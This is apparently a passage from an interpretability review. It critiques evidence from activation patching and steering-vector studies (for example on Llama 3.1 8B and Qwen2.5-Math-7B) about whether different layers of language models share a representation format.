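*Back Attention* (2025) trains new attention weights that give lower layers access to the states of higher ones. This may help a model reason, but it is not evidence that the layers share a format, since the new weights can learn to convert one format into another.

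### When a patch fails

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) moved states between runs of two audio models to repair memory failures. A state from the layer where a probe worked best repaired many failures when inserted at the same layer or up to four layers later. Inserting it eight layers earlier raised accuracy by at most seven points. The same state was inserted each time, so the information was present in every case, and the weaker result does not confirm the paper's conclusion that the information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. The early layers either could not use the state or changed it before it could be used. The earlier position was also twice as far from the source layer as the farthest later one, which could explain part of the difference.

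A failure can even come from something as simple as scale or a missing constant. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, took vectors for Wikipedia topics from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and inserted them at the input to the first layer, in a prompt asking the model to describe them. Without training, the right topic was the best match for the model's description only 1.3% of the time, even though the model had six attempts at different scales. They then trained a map

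f(h) = αh + b

with one number α and one vector b for all topics, leaving the model unchanged. The success rate rose to 79.4%. This map cannot rotate anything, and b is the same for every topic, so whatever distinguishes one topic from another comes from the original direction. The first layers could make use of these directions all along, once the state had the right size and offset. An unrestricted linear map reached 93.7%, so changing the directions helped too, but much less. *Superscopes* (2025) similarly amplifies features before patching them, and can interpret MLP outputs that ordinary Patchscopes rarely can.

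Missing context can also make a patch work poorly. If a researcher replaces a placeholder's state at layer 15, the states at that position in layers 1 to 14 still represent the placeholder, and later positions can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this is one reason the model's descriptions of patched names got worse after about layer 5.

The effect of a patch also depends on where it goes. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) put states from layers 2 to 4 of an 18-layer vision-language model into its last three layers. Patching the image tokens barely changed the output distribution (average KL divergence 0.20), while patching the text tokens changed it far more (34.23). They conclude that image representations undergo little or no transformation across layers. However, the text tokens include the last one, whose state the unembedding reads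 directly, whereas image tokens can affect the output only if the few remaining layers attend to them. Patching the image states into the middle layers, where more layers could still read them, changed the output more (0.89). Replacing the late image states with random vectors would show whether the model still uses them.

### The same behaviour from different layers

Researchers can also compare layers by testing whether steering vectors from different layers change the model's behaviour in the same way. But vectors with the same effect need not represent the same feature. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared two ways of finding vectors that make a model imitate an author. At each layer, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, yet they made the model match the author's style about equally well. Drift between layers cannot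 explain this, because both vectors belong to the same layer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors with different directions also had similar effects, but the ones that differed came from very early layers, so drift is a possible explanation there.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each layer, they used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream after that layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. At 25 of the layers, the vector raised the average score on six benchmarks from 14.3 to between 35.1 and 40.1. Training the whole model raised it to 43.8.

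Such similar scores could mean that the vectors all produce the same feature, with an early vector turning into the later ones as it passes through the network. To check, the researchers measured how each vector changed the states at later layers. The change was fairly consistent across tokens, but it soon became nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at the later layer. They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, each constrained to be perpendicular to the original, and neither performed as well as the original. The direction therefore matters at those two layers, but this result does not show whether vectors from different layers do different things.

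The average changes that the vectors caused in the final state fell into roughly three groups. The change caused by the last layer's vector formed its own group, with a cosine of about 0.21 to the others. The other two groups came from layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26, though the cosine between these groups was still at least 0.75. Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

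The evidence for this is strongest at the last layer. Its vector mainly makes the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier works mostly through the final layer's MLP. The evidence is weaker for the other layers. With a threshold of 0.7, their vectors would fail the direction criterion but pass after translation to the last layer, because their average effects there are similar enough. But those averages do not show which computations produced them, and Sinii and colleagues traced the computations in detail only for the last two layers.
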